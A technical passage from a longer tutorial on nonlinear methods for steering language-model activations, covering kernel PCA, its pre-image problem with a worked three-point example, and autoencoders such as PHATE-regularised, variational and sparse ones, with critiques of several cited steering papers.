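z(a) = (1/√λ) Σᵢ uᵢ κ̃(a, aᵢ)

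Here κ̃(a, aᵢ) is the kernel value after the same centring, with the means taken over the training set. The forward map φ consists of k such sums. At a training point the sum equals λuᵢ, so the coordinate is √λ uᵢ. Apart from the centring and scaling, this is the Nyström formula from the previous section.

### An example with three training points

Take the kernel (xy + 1)² and the training points −1, 0 and 1. The rows of K are (4, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 4). After centring, the rows are (19, −2, −17)/9, (−2, 4, −2)/9 and (−17, −2, 19)/9. This matrix has two nonzero eigenvalues:

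- λ = 4, with eigenvector (−1, 0, 1)/√2
- λ = 2/3, with eigenvector (1, −2, 1)/√6

Multiplying each eigenvector by √λ places the training points at (−1.414, 0.333), (0, −0.667) and (1.414, 0.333). For a new point x, the formula simplifies to

φ(x) = (√2 x, x² − 2/3)

so 0.5 goes to (0.707, −0.417). The first coordinate follows x itself, and the second measures how far x is from zero in either direction. Together they bend the number line into a parabola. This example has more coordinates than the data has dimensions, the reverse of a reduction, but it lets us check everything by hand.

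### A missing factor in a published formula

The appendix to *Curveball Steering* correctly gives the training coordinates as √λ uᵢ (equation 6). Its sum for new points (equation 9) omits the division by √λ, which makes it inconsistent with equation 6. In the example, equation 9 maps 0.5 to (1.414, −0.340) instead of (0.707, −0.417), and the training point 1 to (2.828, 0.272) instead of (1.414, 0.333).

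Each coordinate is wrong by a factor of √λ. The eigenvalues grow with the number of training points, so with thousands of activations the factor could be much larger than 2. A steering vector computed from the training coordinates would be on the wrong scale for new activations, by a different factor in each coordinate.

The mistake probably didn't affect the experiments, because Raval and colleagues fitted kernel PCA with scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. Its *_kernel_pca.py* multiplies the eigenvectors by √λ for training points and divides them by √λ for new points, so the two projections agree. TorchDR, another library, also divides by √λ. *Solving the pre-image problem in kernel PCA* (N'konzi and Klus, 2026) gets the same result by rescaling the eigenvectors at the start. Any implementation based on the appendix needs the missing factor.

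### Polynomial or Gaussian kernels

Raval and colleagues use the polynomial kernel (a · b + c)ᵖ with degree p equal to 2 or 3. The usual alternative is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²), which depends only on the distance between two activations. They prefer the polynomial kernel because it captures the global shape of the data, whereas the Gaussian kernel mainly preserves local structure. A low-degree polynomial also has few parameters, which they expect to help it generalise.

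The first reason matters for steering because edits can move activations away from the training data. A Gaussian kernel gives almost the same coordinates to all activations far from the training points, as the previous section showed for the Nyström formula. A polynomial kernel's coordinates keep changing there, but they grow like the square or cube of the activation's length, so a few unusually long activations can dominate the fit.

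The constant c also affects how well kernel PCA distinguishes an activation a from −a. Expanding the quadratic kernel gives (a · b)² + 2c(a · b) + c². With c = 1 and an activation of length 10 compared with itself, the squared term is 10,000 and the linear term is only 200. The squared term is the same for a and −a, so kernel PCA would mostly ignore the difference between them. Scikit-learn lets the user shrink the inner product before adding the constant, and Raval and colleagues tuned both settings.

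A Gaussian kernel isn't always local, however. If σ is much larger than the distances between activations, the kernel is close to 1 − ‖a − b‖²/(2σ²). Centring this approximation leaves a multiple of the inner product of the centred activations, which gives ordinary PCA. The choice of width can therefore matter as much as the choice of kernel. On handwritten digits, N'konzi and Klus found almost identical reconstruction errors for a wide Gaussian kernel and a cubic one.

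Raval and colleagues chose the settings with the lowest reconstruction error for each model, concept and layer. Their search included linear and Gaussian kernels. Polynomial kernels of degrees 2 and 3 usually reconstructed activations about equally well. They kept 20 coordinates because 10 gave worse reconstruction and steering, while 30 or 50 required more computation without steering substantially better.

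### Why most targets have no exact pre-image

Suppose an editor starts from x = 1, at (1.414, 0.333), and lowers the first coordinate by 0.707, so the target is (0.707, 0.333). Only x = 0.5 has the right first coordinate, but its second is −0.417. The target therefore lies off the parabola, and no value of x maps to it.

Averages have the same problem. The coordinates of −1 and 1 average to (0, 0.333), but the only number with first coordinate 0 is 0, at (0, −0.667). The steering recipe depends on class means in the reduced space, which are also averages and may not correspond to any activation.

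Bakır, Weston and Schölkopf (2004), in *Learning to Find Pre-Images*, state the general problem in the feature space. Reduced coordinates z describe the point

T = (mean of the training features) + Σⱼ zⱼ vⱼ

and an exact pre-image is an activation a with F(a) = T. This is often impossible because the feature space is usually far larger than the activation space. Activations with 2,048 entries trace out a 2,048-dimensional surface among the 2.1 million features of the quadratic kernel, and a weighted sum of points on that surface will generally miss it. With a Gaussian kernel the situation is worse. The features of distinct points are linearly independent, so a weighted sum of training features can equal F(a) only if a is a training point and has all the weight.

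Requiring F(a) = T is stricter than requiring the right k coordinates. When k is much smaller than d, many activations may share the chosen coordinates and differ in their other features. The standard compromise, as in the tutorial *Kernel Principal Component Analysis and its Applications in Face Recognition* (2012), is to choose the activation that minimises ‖F(a) − T‖². This distance splits into two parts:

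‖F(a) − T‖² = ‖φ(a) − z‖² + (squared length of the part of F̃(a) outside the k directions)

The first part is the error in the coordinates. The second is smaller for activations that the k directions describe well. The minimum balances the two, so the activation found there may not have the chosen coordinates, even when some other activation has them exactly.

In the example, two directions capture all the variance, so the second part is zero. For the target (0.707, 0.333), the distance to minimise is

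2(x − 0.5)² + (x² − 1)²

Its derivative, 4(x³ − 0.5), is zero at x = 0.794. This is the nearest pre-image, but it maps to (1.122, −0.037), which is still 0.56 from the target.

There may also be more than one nearest pre-image. The target (0, 1.333) is equally close to the images of x = 1 and x = −1. If its first coordinate increases slightly, x = 1 becomes the nearest pre-image, and if it decreases slightly, x = −1 does. An inverse map that always returned the nearest pre-image would therefore jump between −1 and 1 as that coordinate crossed zero.

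### Fixed-point iteration

Mika, Schölkopf and colleagues (1998), in *Kernel PCA and De-Noising in Feature Spaces*, worked on the problem in order to remove noise from data. Their method for the Gaussian kernel searches for the nearest pre-image directly. First write the target as a weighted sum of training features, T = Σᵢ γᵢ F(aᵢ). The weights are

γᵢ = 1/n + Σⱼ zⱼ uᵢⱼ / √λⱼ

where uᵢⱼ is entry i of eigenvector j. A Gaussian kernel gives every activation a feature vector of length 1, so minimising the distance to T is the same as maximising F(a) · T. Setting the derivative to zero gives

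a = Σᵢ γᵢ κ(a, aᵢ) aᵢ / Σᵢ γᵢ κ(a, aᵢ)

The unknown a appears on both sides of the equation, so the method starts from a guess, computes the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing.

Each guess is a weighted average of training activations, but some of the weights can be negative. If the positive and negative terms in the denominator nearly cancel, the next guess can land far away. N'konzi and Klus describe the method as numerically unstable and sensitive to the starting point. Bakır and colleagues say that it may settle on a local optimum and that every new target requires another search. Steering would therefore require at least one search per token.

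This iteration doesn't carry over directly to the polynomial kernel, whose feature vectors have different lengths. Gradient descent works for any differentiable kernel but has the same problem with local optima. Some polynomial kernels allow an exact solution. For the kernel (a · b)³, the inner product of F(a) with the features of a unit vector along axis i is aᵢ³, so its cube root recovers aᵢ. Bakır and colleagues report that this exact method usually works worse in practice than the approximate ones, because it assumes an exact pre-image exists.

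### Kernel ridge regression

Bakır and colleagues proposed learning the inverse instead. Each training activation aᵢ is a known answer for its own coordinates zᵢ, so the n pairs can train a regression from coordinates to activations. Kernel ridge regression has the same form as the radial basis function inverse from the previous section:

ψ(z) = Σᵢ κ′(z, zᵢ) bᵢ

Here κ′, a kernel on the reduced space, replaces g. The linear system changes only by a constant δ added to the diagonal of G, which gives (G + δI)B = X. A positive δ makes the solution more stable, but the map may miss the training points slightly.

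Bakır and colleagues tested the learned inverse by adding heavy noise to 100 images of handwritten digits and trying to remove it with kernel PCA fitted on 100 clean images. The learned inverse had a mean squared error of 29.2, against 31.6 for a direct search. Linear PCA had an error of only 13.8, yet its images looked worse. They concluded that squared error does not match what the user wants. The same could be true of activations, where the aim is to change the network's output in a particular way.

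In another test, they took every twentieth frame of a 1,000-frame video of a turning head and used kernel PCA to generate the frames between them. They interpolated the coordinates over time and mapped the results back to 100 × 100 pixel images. This is close to what someone editing activations wants, since the intermediate points follow a curve through the data. However, they chose the settings by judging which new frames looked best.

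They also warn that the regression can fail when a target is far from the training points. Strong steering produces such targets. As the coordinates move away from the training set, the output shrinks towards the zero vector if κ′ is Gaussian and grows like a power of the distance if κ′ is polynomial.

Scikit-learn's inverse follows this method and is off by default. It uses the same kernel for both maps, applied to activations in the forward map and to coordinates in the inverse, and δ defaults to 1. In the three-point example, the inverse with the default δ maps the target (0.707, 0.333) to 0.45, and a round trip takes 1 to 0.90. With δ close to zero, the inverse maps the target to 0.50 and reproduces all the training points, but a round trip still takes 0.5 to 0.39.

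N'konzi and Klus found more serious failures. They fitted kernel PCA with a narrow Gaussian kernel to points on two nested circles, and scikit-learn's inverse put some points from one circle on the other. Adjusting δ alone did not fix this. On handwritten digits with a linear kernel, scikit-learn's inverse had a mean squared error of 0.35, compared with 0.0053 for PCA's inverse. A note in the scikit-learn code recommends ordinary PCA for the linear kernel, because this inverse does not restore the mean of the data. Raval and colleagues subtract the mean from their activations first, which avoids that fault.

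### Nadaraya–Watson averaging

The Nadaraya–Watson estimator avoids both the search and the regression. It is a version of the neighbour averaging from the previous section, applied to all the training activations:

ψ(z) = Σᵢ wᵢ aᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Raval and colleagues set σ by default to the median distance between training points in the reduced space. In the example, the distances are √3, √3 and 2√2, so σ = √3. For the target (0.707, 0.333), the training points −1, 0 and 1 get weights of 0.47, 0.78 and 0.92, and their weighted average is 0.21. The nearest pre-image is 0.794. Mapping the training point 1 to the reduced space and back gives 0.39.

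Both results shrink towards the mean because distant points keep a lot of weight. A smaller σ reduces the shrinkage. For this example, the table compares the inverses, including an affine map that N'konzi and Klus propose.

| Inverse map | Target (0.707, 0.333) | Round trip of 0.5 | Round trip of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest pre-image | 0.79 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Kernel ridge, δ = 1 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
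| Kernel ridge, δ near 0 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| Nadaraya–Watson, σ = √3 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Nadaraya–Watson, σ = 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Affine map | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Since the weights are positive and the formula divides by their sum, the output always lies in the convex hull of the training activations, the smallest convex region that contains them all. In the example, the hull is the interval from −1 to 1. In 2,048 dimensions, the hull of 2,000 activations has at most 1,999 dimensions, so a new activation will almost never lie in it.

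This also limits strong edits. As the steering strength increases, the weights concentrate on whichever training point lies furthest along the steering direction. Beyond some strength, ψ returns nearly the same training activation whatever the starting point. This prevents extreme outputs, but increasing the strength further has almost no effect.

Adding the residual back, as Raval and colleagues do, makes up for some of the shrinkage. For the edit that starts from x = 1, the residual is 1 − 0.39 = 0.61, so the result is 0.21 + 0.61, or about 0.81. This is close to 0.794 partly by luck, because the residual measures the error at the starting point, and the error at the target could be quite different.

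### An affine inverse

N'konzi and Klus propose a much simpler inverse. With ā as the mean training activation, it is

ψ(z) = ā + Σⱼ (zⱼ/√λⱼ) Σᵢ uᵢⱼ (aᵢ − ā)

The map multiplies each coordinate by a fixed vector in activation space. It has no settings to tune, though they also give a version with a ridge term. With a linear kernel, it is exactly PCA's inverse. Among all inverses that consist of a matrix and a shift by the mean, it has the smallest squared error on the training data. They also show that it returns the exact pre-image whenever one exists, provided the kernel's features can express the original entries, as those of (a · b + 1)² can.

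In the example, the formula reduces to ψ(z) = 0.707 z₁. The round trip is exact for every x, including points outside the training set. But the map ignores the second coordinate, so it sends the target to 0.5, although the nearest pre-image is 0.794.

This inverse is poorly suited to nonlinear steering because, as with PCA, editing the coordinates and adding the residual back amounts to linear steering. If the fit keeps every component with a nonzero eigenvalue, the map reproduces the training data exactly, and steering along the difference between the class means in the reduced space adds a multiple of the ordinary vector μ₁ − μ₀, even though the forward map is nonlinear.

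An affine inverse also can't reconstruct the training data better than PCA. Its outputs lie in an affine subspace of at most k dimensions, and PCA finds the subspace of that kind with the lowest squared error. N'konzi and Klus's digit experiments, which fitted 2,000 images and measured the mean squared error on 1,000 held-out images, are consistent with this.

| Kernel and inverse | Error, 50 coordinates | Error, 100 coordinates |
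|---|---|---|
| Linear kernel, affine inverse (PCA) | 0.0053 | 0.00059 |
| Gaussian kernel, affine inverse | 0.0055 | 0.0011 |
| Gaussian kernel, kernel ridge inverse | 0.0031 | 0.00066 |

With 50 coordinates, kernel PCA had a lower error than PCA only when its inverse was also nonlinear. With 100, PCA had a lower error than kernel PCA with either inverse. When the images were very noisy, the affine and kernel ridge inverses did about equally well.

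### Which inverse did Raval and colleagues use?

The appendix to *Curveball Steering* is inconsistent about how Raval and colleagues computed pre-images. It says they used Nadaraya–Watson for their synthetic data and kernel ridge regression for the language model activations, but then says they found Nadaraya–Watson more stable for steering. The main text describes the inverse as a kernel-weighted reconstruction, which sounds more like Nadaraya–Watson.

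Their ridge formula raises a further question. It differs from scikit-learn's by using the kernel matrix of the activations rather than that of the coordinates:

a* = Âᵀ(K̃ + δI)⁻¹c

Here the rows of Â are the centred training activations, and c is a vector that encodes the target coordinates. The output is linear in c. If c is also linear in the coordinates, the inverse is linear, and steering with it would add the same vector to every activation. Kernel PCA would then determine the direction and size of the step, but the path would be straight. Nadaraya–Watson is nonlinear, and so is scikit-learn's inverse for polynomial kernels of degree 2 or more. The choice of inverse therefore affects whether the method steers along a curve, and anyone reproducing the results would need the code to see which inverse was used.

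### What it costs

Fitting kernel PCA to n training activations of dimension d takes time proportional to n²d for the kernel matrix and n³ for its eigenvectors, so doubling the number of activations makes the second step take eight times as long. Raval and colleagues had several thousand activations per concept and used a subset of 1,500 to 2,000 to save computation. Finding only the leading eigenvectors is faster, but scikit-learn does this automatically only when the user requests fewer than 10 coordinates. With 20, it computes the full decomposition unless the user chooses another solver.

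After fitting, processing each new token takes time proportional to nd, because the forward map compares its activation with every training activation. The Nadaraya–Watson and kernel ridge inverses also combine n vectors of length d. With n = 2,000 and d = 2,048, each pass takes about 4 million multiplications. Steering with the residual requires one forward pass and two inverse passes, or about 12 million multiplications per token at each steered layer, compared with about 2,000 for linear steering. A model with a billion parameters already performs roughly a billion multiplications per token, so steering adds only about 1% per steered layer, but the training activations have to stay in memory.

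Once fitted, the affine inverse needs only kd multiplications, though the forward map still needs nd. With 2,000 training and 2,000 test images, N'konzi and Klus found the affine inverse to be 160 times faster on average than kernel ridge regression.

For larger training sets, random Fourier features can approximate the kernel. They replace each data point with a fixed number of random features whose inner products are close to the kernel values, and ordinary PCA then runs on those features. The amount of computation needed to place a new point no longer depends on n. N'konzi and Klus used 2,000 random features to fit 60,000 handwritten digits, and their affine inverse took 3 to 7 seconds, compared with 27 to 35 for kernel ridge regression. With a narrow Gaussian kernel (σ = 5), the affine inverse had about a ninth of the regression's error, but with a wide one (σ = 40) the regression had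 the lower error, 0.0047 compared with 0.0062. The approximation works only for kernels that depend on the difference between two points, so it can't be used with the polynomial kernels that Raval and colleagues prefer.

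## Autoencoders that learn both maps together

Kernel PCA has a formula for its forward map but leaves the user to choose an inverse. An autoencoder learns the two together. Its forward map φ is a neural network called the encoder, and its inverse map ψ is another called the decoder. Training adjusts the weights of both to lower the reconstruction loss, the average squared residual over the n training activations:

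L_rec = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − ψ(φ(aᵢ))‖²

Since k is much smaller than d, the networks can't just copy the activation. Duque and colleagues note that a linear autoencoder learns the same subspace as PCA, so any improvement on PCA must come from the nonlinear layers.

Once trained, both networks can process new inputs without the training activations. With hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, the encoder takes about 2.3 million multiplications for an activation with 4,096 entries, and the decoder takes about the same. Steering with the residual (one encoder pass and two decoder passes) therefore takes about 7 million multiplications per token. Kernel PCA with 2,000 training activations of that size would take about 25 million.

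### Reconstruction leaves the coordinates arbitrary

Let h be any invertible change of coordinates. Replace the encoder with h(φ(a)) and the decoder with ψ(h⁻¹(z)). The round trip is now

ψ(h⁻¹(h(φ(a)))) = ψ(φ(a))

so every residual is the same as before, and so is the loss. Training has no reason to prefer one version to the other, except that some are easier for the networks to learn.

Suppose the activations lie on a quarter circle, and one autoencoder's coordinate t runs evenly from 0 at 0° to 1 at 90°. A second autoencoder uses t² as its coordinate, and its decoder takes the square root before mapping back to the circle. Both reconstruct every activation perfectly. In both, the average of the two end coordinates is 0.5, but the first autoencoder decodes this to 45° and the second to about 64°. Starting at 0° and adding 0.5 to the coordinate twice gives two steps of 45° in the first autoencoder,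 and steps of about 64° and 26° in the second.

With two or more coordinates, h can also bend straight lines. The steering recipe uses means, differences and straight lines in the reduced space, and the reconstruction loss does not determine any of them. *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* (2025), a survey of autoencoders for language, notes that edits which exploit linear structure assume a roughly linear and convex reduced space, which limits where they apply. Making that assumption reasonable requires a second loss that favours some arrangements of the coordinates over others.

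### How PHATE measures distance

Two of the autoencoders below take their arrangement of points from PHATE, a method designed for charts of cells (Moon, van Dijk and colleagues, 2019, *Visualizing Structure and Transitions in High-Dimensional Biological Data*). Like diffusion maps, PHATE uses random walks through the data, but it compares them differently.

1. Compute the similarity of each pair of points, adjusted for how crowded each one's surroundings are:

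   κ(a, b) = ½ exp(−(‖a − b‖/rₐ)¹⁰) + ½ exp(−(‖a − b‖/r_b)¹⁰)

Here rₐ is the distance from a to its fifth nearest neighbour. The power of 10 makes the similarity drop steeply beyond that distance. The 5 and the 10 are recommended settings that the user can change.

2. Divide each row of the similarity matrix by its sum. The entries are now the probabilities P of walking from one point to another in one step.

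3. Raise P to the power t, which gives the probabilities after t steps. More steps smooth away more noise, but too many steps merge branches that should stay separate. PHATE computes the entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues for each t. The entropy falls quickly while the extra steps remove noise and slowly once they remove real structure, and PHATE picks a t near the bend.

4. Let pₐ be the row of t-step probabilities for walks that start at a. The potential distance between two points is

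   D(a, b) = ‖log pₐ − log p_b‖

5. Find positions in the reduced space whose straight-line distances match D as closely as possible.

The logarithm makes the distance depend on the ratios between probabilities instead of their differences. If walks from a reach some distant point with probability 0.01 and walks from b reach it with probability 0.02, the log probabilities differ by 0.69, the same as for 0.1 and 0.2. Diffusion maps compare the probabilities themselves, so the largest ones dominate and faraway points have little effect on the distance. But the neighbourhoods must overlap enough for walks to cross the data, which could be a problem for activations that form tight, separate clusters.

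### Matching given positions

PHATE places only its training points, like the methods in the earlier sections. Duque and colleagues' geometry regularised autoencoder supplies the missing maps. They first run PHATE, or any similar method, to get a position zᵢ* for each training point. They then train an autoencoder on

L = L_rec + λ Σᵢ ‖φ(aᵢ) − zᵢ*‖²

This resembles Aumon and colleagues' random forest autoencoder, but the decoder here outputs data points, so it can serve as an inverse map.

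The best λ varied between datasets. A rolled-up sheet needed a low value and images of a rotating teapot a high one. Duque and colleagues avoid tuning it by lowering λ during training, according to

λ = 100 / (1 + exp(0.2 (epoch − N/2)))

where an epoch is one pass through the data and N is the total number of epochs. The encoder mostly copies PHATE's arrangement in the first half of training, and the second half mostly improves the reconstruction.

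They tested the method with two coordinates on six datasets. The table shows R² and error for held-out points, averaged over ten runs. R² measures how well a linear regression on the coordinates predicts a known property of the data, such as the teapot's angle. For data that form loops, the regression uses the angle around the loop's centre. The error is the mean squared residual.

| Data | R², plain | R², regularised | R², UMAP | Error, plain | Error, regularised | Error, UMAP |
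|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolled-up sheet | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.0210 | 0.0034 | 0.0042 |
| Rotated digits | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.0088 | 0.0027 | 0.0653 |
| Rotating teapot | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0085 | 0.0032 | 0.0160 |
| Faces | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.0143 | 0.0092 | 0.0292 |
| Moving character | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.0439 | 0.0410 | 0.0855 |
| Stem cells | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.7366 | 0.7440 | 0.7741 |

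The plain autoencoder's low R² values are what one would expect if accurate reconstruction doesn't determine how the points are arranged. The clearest example is a rival method on the teapot images, an autoencoder that penalises placing neighbours far apart or other pairs close together. It had the lowest reconstruction error of any method (0.0027), but its R² was only 0.25.

More surprisingly, the added loss improved reconstruction on five of the six datasets. An extra term can't lower the smallest residual that the networks could achieve, so the plain autoencoder must have got stuck before reaching it. This may be because many of its charts fold over themselves. Points from different parts of the data then share the same coordinates, so the decoder can't reconstruct both well. Starting from PHATE's positions avoids many of these folds.

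Duque and colleagues also tested decoding between training points, which matters more for editing. They rotated two digits through a full turn, left some images out of training, and decoded points halfway between the neighbours of each missing image. The plain autoencoder failed completely on some of these points, typically where the training points were sparse or where the two digits' paths crossed. The regularised autoencoder made fewer large errors.

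However, the coordinates reproduce any mistakes in the positions they copy. If the original method tears a continuous sheet in two, as UMAP did with the rolled-up sheet, the encoder learns to stretch the gap between the halves. PHATE also needed some tuning for each dataset. A better arrangement doesn't always bring a better reconstruction, as with the stem cell data.

### Matching chosen distances

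The autoencoder can also learn from distances directly. Sun, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Geometry-Aware Generative Autoencoders for Warped Riemannian Metric Learning and Generative Modeling*, train on

L = λ₁ L_dist + λ₂ L_rec

L_dist = (1/n) Σ exp(−ζ dᵢⱼ) (‖φ(aᵢ) − φ(aⱼ)‖ − dᵢⱼ)²

where the sum runs over pairs of training points. The distances dᵢⱼ can come from PHATE or from any other source, and the exponential gives more weight to points that are close together. PHATE's own last step also fits positions to distances, but here the encoder does the fitting while it learns to support reconstruction.

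If the encoder matched every distance exactly, the only freedom left in h would be to rotate, reflect or shift the coordinates. None of these affects the decoded mean of a class or the decoded path between two points, so the arbitrariness would be gone. But flat coordinates can't match every set of distances. For example, suppose four points A, B, C and D are spaced evenly, in that order, around a loop of length 4, and distance is measured along the loop. A and C are 2 apart, and B and D are each 1 from both, so in flat coordinates B and D must both sit at the midpoint between A and C, even though they should be 2 apart. Adding more coordinates doesn't help. The exponential weight shifts the error onto the long distances first.

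Sun and colleagues tested the distance loss on simulated cell measurements by computing the correlation between distances in the reduced space and the true distances along the noise-free data. For data with branching paths, the correlation was 0.43 for a plain autoencoder and 0.60 with the distance loss. For clusters, it rose from 0.35 to 0.65, but that run used the distance loss alone, so it doesn't show whether one network can have both the better distances and a good decoder.

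For steering, the choice of distance probably matters more than the choice of network. PHATE distances describe how the activations are arranged, but the same loss can instead use distances between the model's outputs, which would describe the activations' effects.

### Using clusters as labels

Self-supervised network projection (SSNP) relies on much coarser information. Espadoto, Hirata and Telea (2021), in *Self-supervised Dimensionality Reduction with Neural Networks and Pseudo-labeling*, run a clustering algorithm on the data and use each point's cluster as its label yᵢ. They then add a second output to the decoder, which predicts the label:

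L = L_rec − (1/n) Σᵢ log q(yᵢ | φ(aᵢ))

Here q is the probability the network gives the correct label, and L_rec is a cross-entropy instead of a squared error, so activations would need rescaling, as with NNInv. In *Improving Self-Supervised Dimensionality Reduction*, Oliveira, Espadoto and colleagues acknowledge that creating the labels complicates the procedure, and they compare ways to create them.

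The classification loss preserves cluster membership. On handwritten digits, 77% of a point's nearest neighbours in the reduced space showed the same digit, compared with 73% for a plain autoencoder and 94% for t-SNE. The gain over the plain autoencoder was similarly modest on images of clothing, phone motion data and news articles. Reconstruction was slightly worse, with held-out errors 7–10% higher on three datasets and no visible change on the fourth.

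Training with the true labels raised the share for digits to 99%, but more of the neighbours in the reduced space were points that had not been close in the original data. If the labels were the two classes of a steering dataset, the classes would separate cleanly partly because the encoder was trained to separate them, so the distance between them would mean little.

The charts are also star-shaped. Each cluster forms an arm, with confidently classified points near the tip and borderline ones near the centre, so position along an arm reflects the classifier's confidence as well as the content of the data. A straight line from one tip to another passes through or near the borderline cases, which may not suit every edit.

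### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder treats the coordinates as random. For each activation, the encoder outputs a mean mⱼ and a standard deviation sⱼ for every coordinate j. Training draws coordinates from this distribution, zⱼ = mⱼ + sⱼεⱼ, where εⱼ is standard Gaussian noise, and decodes them. With a squared reconstruction error, the loss for one activation is

L = (average over the noise of ‖a − ψ(z)‖²) + (β/2) Σⱼ (mⱼ² + sⱼ² − 1 − log sⱼ²)

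The last term measures how far each coordinate's distribution is from a standard Gaussian, called the prior, and β sets the term's weight. The term is zero when m = 0 and s = 1. For m = 2 and s = 0.5, the sum is 4.64, so the coordinate adds 2.32β to the loss.

The noise makes the decoder give similar outputs for nearby coordinates, and the prior packs the training points around the origin with fewer gaps. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) lists easier sampling and interpolation as the benefits of the Gaussian prior. Both would be useful to someone who moves coordinates to places where no activation has been mapped.

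But the prior constrains the overall shape of the cloud of points, which is weaker than constraining the distances between them. For example, we can rotate each point in a round, two-dimensional Gaussian cloud about the centre by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre. The cloud keeps exactly the same shape, but straight lines through the centre become spirals. The noise discourages extreme twists of this kind but doesn't rule out mild ones.

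A coordinate that ignores the activation completely incurs no penalty from the prior, so training may abandon a coordinate that improves reconstruction by less than its penalty. The prior also puts the most probability at the origin, but if the activations form a loop, the origin may be in its empty middle. Duque and colleagues left variational autoencoders out of their comparison because they consider a Gaussian prior inadequate for the shapes of many real datasets.

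Most variational autoencoders for language decode vectors into text. The model in *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models*, for example, compresses a sentence into a vector, and a language model writes a sentence from it, so editing the vector changes the sentence. Changing an existing model partway through its computation instead requires a decoder that outputs that model's activations.

### Far from the training data

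All of these encoders return coordinates for any list of d numbers, including random noise. With a Gaussian kernel, the coordinates approach a fixed point as an activation moves away from the training data. But the autoencoders described here mostly use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. A network of these units is piecewise linear, so its coordinates keep changing at a constant rate far enough out in any direction, even though no training data there support them.

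If an activation a is unlike the training set, ψ(φ(a)) will usually be a poor copy of it, so its residual will be large. A user can compare this residual with those of held-out activations before trusting the activation's coordinates. The average training loss can't replace this check, because it doesn't measure how well the autoencoder reconstructs that particular activation.

A small residual shows that the activation lies near the surface the decoder can produce. That surface continues past the data, so a small residual doesn't prove safety either. A ReLU decoder fitted to the quarter circle would eventually continue beyond 90° in a straight line, and a point on that line could have zero residual.

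Sun and colleagues add a separate score s(a), designed to be near zero on the data and to grow away from it. One version trains a network to separate real data points from copies with added noise. The other uses the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, a regression method that reports how unsure it is:

s(a) = κ(a, a) − kₐᵀ (K + δI)⁻¹ kₐ

where κ is a Gaussian kernel, kₐ lists the similarities between a and the training points, K holds the similarities among the training points and δ is a small constant. Close to the training points the two terms nearly cancel, and far from them only κ(a, a) = 1 remains.

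Sun and colleagues used the encoder to measure lengths in the data space (a pullback metric) and estimated the shortest distance between points on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Adding the score to the encoder reduced the mean squared error from 272 to 4.1, because paths that left the surface were no longer measured as short.

When an editor changes an activation's coordinates from z to z′ and adds the residual r back, the next layer receives ψ(z′) + r. With PCA, this activation has exactly the coordinates z′, but an autoencoder may give it different ones, because adding r can change the encoder's output differently at ψ(z′) than at ψ(z). The editor therefore also needs to run the encoder on the edited activation and check how far its coordinates are from z′.

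### Autoencoders on language model activations

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, fitted two versions of a geometry-aware autoencoder to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 4,096 numbers per activation. They took activations from layer 28 at the last token of questions such as which day comes a given number of days after Monday, and similar questions about months, letters and ages. The encoder had hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, and the decoder had the same layers in reverse order.

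The first version uses PCA to cut each activation to 64 numbers and then reduces these to two coordinates with PHATE distances. Two coordinates leave room for a loop such as the weekdays. The loss adds a third term to the distance and reconstruction terms:

L_cycle = average of ‖φ(ψ(φ(a))) − φ(a)‖²

This trains the encoder to map a reconstructed activation to the same coordinates as the original. It applies only at the coordinates of training activations, so it doesn't guarantee that decoding and re-encoding edited coordinates will recover them.

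The second version skips PCA and takes its distances from the model's answers. Let p and q be the probabilities that the model gives to the seven weekdays, plus one entry for everything else, after two different prompts. Their Hellinger distance is

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

The distance runs from 0 for identical output distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the model puts all its probability on Monday after one prompt, that prompt is at distance 1 from any prompt where the model puts all its probability on another day, whether Tuesday or Thursday. The distances can therefore reflect the order of the days only through prompts where the model splits its probability between days. Seven points equally far apart need at least six dimensions, and Oozeer and colleagues use as many coordinates as there are possible answers: 7 for weekdays, 12 for months, 22 for letters and 91 for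 ages. This version drops the cycle loss and adds a pointwise loss based on the square roots of the output probabilities.

The training sets are small. The weekday set has 1,029 activations, from 49 questions in 21 phrasings each. Oozeer and colleagues trained on 823 of them and validated on 206. Since 823 isn't a multiple of 21, at least one question has phrasings in both the training and validation sets, which makes the validation easier than a test on new questions would be. The 823 training activations also span at most 823 of the 4,096 dimensions. They give no information about how the encoder should respond to variation in the other 3,273 or more, so a prompt on another subject could get almost any coordinates.

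The second version steered more successfully than the first, but it steers without the decoder. It uses the encoder to measure the length of a path through activation space, and every point on the path is already a full activation. So its steering results don't show whether a decoder can turn edited coordinates into activations that the model can use.

A natural language autoencoder does use both maps, with text in place of coordinates. As *VERS* (2026) describes it, one language model writes a description of an activation and another rebuilds the activation from the description. To edit the activation, *VERS* changes the description, rebuilds an activation from the old and new texts, and adds the difference to the original:

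a_new = a + ψ(new text) − ψ(old text)

This is the same as decoding the new text and adding back the residual. A steering policy built from such edits cut the length of models' reasoning by 30–35% on 400 mathematics questions, though accuracy on competition problems fell by 3–7 percentage points. Descriptions are easy to read and change, but we can't average them or measure distances between them, so the steering recipe from the first section doesn't apply to them directly.

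### Sparse autoencoders

The most familiar autoencoders in research on language models are sparse autoencoders, and they do almost the reverse of dimensionality reduction. Their code usually has more entries than the activation, but only a few are nonzero at a time. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), a study of flattery in language models, gives the standard form, which in this notation is

c = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

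ψ(c) = W_dec c + b_dec

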